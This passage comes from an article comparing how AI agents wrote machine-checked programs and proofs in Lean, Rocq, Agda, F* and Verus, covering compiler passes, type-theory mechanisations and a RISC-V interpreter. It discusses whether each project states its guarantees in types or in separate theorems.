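| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.8% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

GCC, a widely used unverified compiler, produced small programs that ran in about 20% less time than CompCert's. GPT-6-astra's Lean version therefore closed more than half of that gap.

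GPT-6-astra was the only model to add new verified passes, and it did so only in Lean. One of them reorders neighbouring instructions that don't depend on each other:

```
before              after
a := b + c          d := load x
d := load x         a := b + c
```

After one instruction, the two programs have computed different things, so a proof that compared them at every step would fail. GPT-6-astra's proof uses an extra relation for this midpoint and shows that the programs agree again after the second instruction.

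Its other two passes copy code, either to unroll loops or to separate execution paths. One proof covers both passes, whichever copies the program runs, so the agent could adjust when to copy without proving anything new. DeepSeek and Kimi changed only such strategies, mainly by tuning existing passes.

Both compilers state their correctness as separate theorems, so Lean's lead isn't evidence for either style. It may not be evidence for Lean either, because each model had only one attempt per version. GPT-6-astra completed full builds of 106 variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq, so it had more chances to find improvements in Lean. The agents also tuned their changes on the same programs the team used to measure them, so the gains may be smaller on other code. The Lean compilers took about twice as long to compile a program as the Rocq ones.

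### Types and contracts in F* and Verus

*Proofs Promptly* (Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) gives a self-described anecdotal account of agents writing thousands of lines of machine-checked code. The agents implemented verified data structures for a standard library, translated unverified code into a formal language while working out the code's specification, and moved existing proofs to new frameworks. An expert described each problem in ordinary language, reviewed the agents' specifications, and occasionally supplied an important invariant.

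In the 253-commit change to F* code, experts wrote the specifications themselves, as dependently typed interfaces. Agents changed hundreds of files, using existing proofs in the repository as examples. The developers rely on the interfaces for correctness. Type checking presumably also let the agents work through such a large change one error at a time. The developers' one-paragraph account, in F*'s chapter on rubrics, templates and audits, doesn't name the repository or say how long the work took.

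Agents have since written larger programs in F*. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a garbage collector for OCaml and an implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Each has more than 100,000 lines of F* and Pulse, about as many as Swamy's AutoCLRS. Agents wrote the whole garbage collector, and the developers tested it as a replacement for the one in OCaml 4.14.0. The TLS program can exchange data with OpenSSL, a standard implementation. These tests matter because they compare the programs with software that was not derived from the same specification.

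Verus projects also put the main guarantees in contracts. In *APAS-VERUS*, Milnes (2026) reports using AI to implement all 121 algorithm variants in a textbook, 81 of them parallel, and verifying them in Verus.

### The same theory in Agda, Rocq and Lean

The closest side-by-side comparison comes from research on type theory. *Definitional Inversion, Without Normalisation* (Carneiro, Coquand and colleagues, 2026) proves, for example, that if two function types are equal, then their argument types are equal and so are their result types. This is obvious for simple types. But in a dependently typed language, types contain programs, so a long chain of computations could conceivably connect two function types whose parts differ. Verifying a proof assistant's kernel requires ruling this out.

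Carneiro and colleagues mechanised the argument in all three languages. One difference was how they represented variables. A term is well scoped if each of its variables refers to something that the term or its context introduces. In simplified Lean notation, the two possibilities are:

```
-- scoping in the type
inductive Term : Nat → Type where
  | var : Fin n → Term n
  | lam : Term (n + 1) → Term n
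  | app : Term n → Term n → Term n

-- scoping stated separately
inductive Raw : Type where
  | var : Nat → Raw
  | lam : Raw → Raw
  | app : Raw → Raw → Raw
```

`Term n` contains the terms that may use `n` variables from their context. The body of a function (`lam`) may use one more variable, the function's argument. A term of this type cannot contain an undefined variable. `Raw` allows terms with undefined variables, so the typing rules have to exclude them. The Agda and Rocq versions build scoping into the terms, while the Lean version leaves it to the typing rules.

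The languages swap styles for another property. The proof describes programs by finite observations, such as a list of input-output pairs for a function. Such a list makes sense only if compatible inputs have compatible outputs. The Lean version uses a subtype to package each observation with a proof of this condition, while the Agda and Rocq versions pass the proof around separately. All three versions therefore mix intrinsic and extrinsic verification.

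All three versions also add premises to the equality rules that repeat derivable facts. These premises make the rules longer, but they supply the facts needed in each case of a proof by induction over the rules. Carneiro and colleagues proved that the longer rules allow exactly the same equations as the shorter ones, so a reader can check the shorter rules and rely on that theorem for the longer ones.

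Claude wrote the entire Agda version, with a lot of human guidance. People wrote the Lean and Rocq versions with Claude's help, particularly in translating proofs between languages. The model was Opus 4.7 for Lean and Opus 4.8 for Agda and Rocq. Claude's help became more erratic as the proofs became subtler.

Carneiro and colleagues' comparison describes these choices without ranking them. Comparing the lengths of the three versions wouldn't show which choice is best, because the versions cover different amounts of the theory. Only the Lean version includes dependent pairs, for example, and the Rocq version lacks general recursion. The amount of work Claude did also varied. But Claude could write a complete development with scoping in the types, at least when experts guided it.

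### Where each project put its guarantees

An agent that designed a program without human help did only one of the two things one might expect: putting local invariants in types and putting end-to-end properties in theorems. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a family of processors. They supplied the requirements, and nobody intervened after that. In 30 minutes, the agent wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, which another tool translated into C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests, also written by a model, and didn't crash during 12 hours of testing on automatically generated inputs.

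A RISC-V processor of this kind has 32 registers, and the first always contains zero. Both facts could go in the type of the processor's state. The agent used an ordinary list and proved lemmas instead:

```
Lemma global_reg_length : forall s i,
  length (regs s) = 32 ->
  length (regs (step s i)) = 32.
```

The lemma shows that an instruction `i` preserves the number of registers, but not that the first state has 32 of them. A vector of length 32 would have enforced that number in every state, including the first.

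Fang and Xiong ran the same task with Dafny, and the agent didn't complete the verification within 30 minutes. They think Rocq helped because it showed the agent what remained to be proved, while the Dafny run produced solver timeouts. They did only one run in each language.

Here is where the main projects put the two kinds of property:

| Project | Local properties | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|
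| CertiRocq's ANF step | Premises of the theorem | Separate theorem |
| CompCert4Lean | Partly with the data, as in its memory model | Separate theorem |
| RISC-V interpreter | Separate lemmas | Separate lemmas |
| Type theory in Agda and Rocq | Scoping in types, validity of observations separate | Separate theorems |
| Type theory in Lean | Validity of observations in types, scoping separate | Separate theorems |
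| 253-commit F* change | Dependently typed interfaces | Dependently typed interfaces |
| AutoCLRS | Types and contracts | Contracts, with lemmas that explain them |

The expected division holds for some projects, but the language is a better guide to where the main guarantee is stated. In Rocq, Lean and Agda it is a separate theorem, as it also was for Spiwack's SAT solver and the key-value stores built by Inductive Deductive Synthesis. In F* and Verus it is usually part of a contract or type, even when it covers everything an algorithm must do. The placement of local properties varies more, and sometimes the same project treats two of them differently.

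When F*'s developers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a list reversal function that gives back the original list when applied twice, it wrote a plain function and three lemmas. The double-reversal property relates two calls to the function, and even in F* it became a separate theorem. The file had 43 lines and cost about $0.33 to produce.

In the largest projects, agents mostly used a style that people had already chosen. Claude followed a human proof for CertiRocq, CompCert4Lean had to preserve CompCert's theorems, and the F* agents worked behind interfaces that experts had written. The RISC-V agent had more freedom and chose plain types, but under Fang and Xiong's workflow it was already meant to write functions first and separate propositions about them afterwards.
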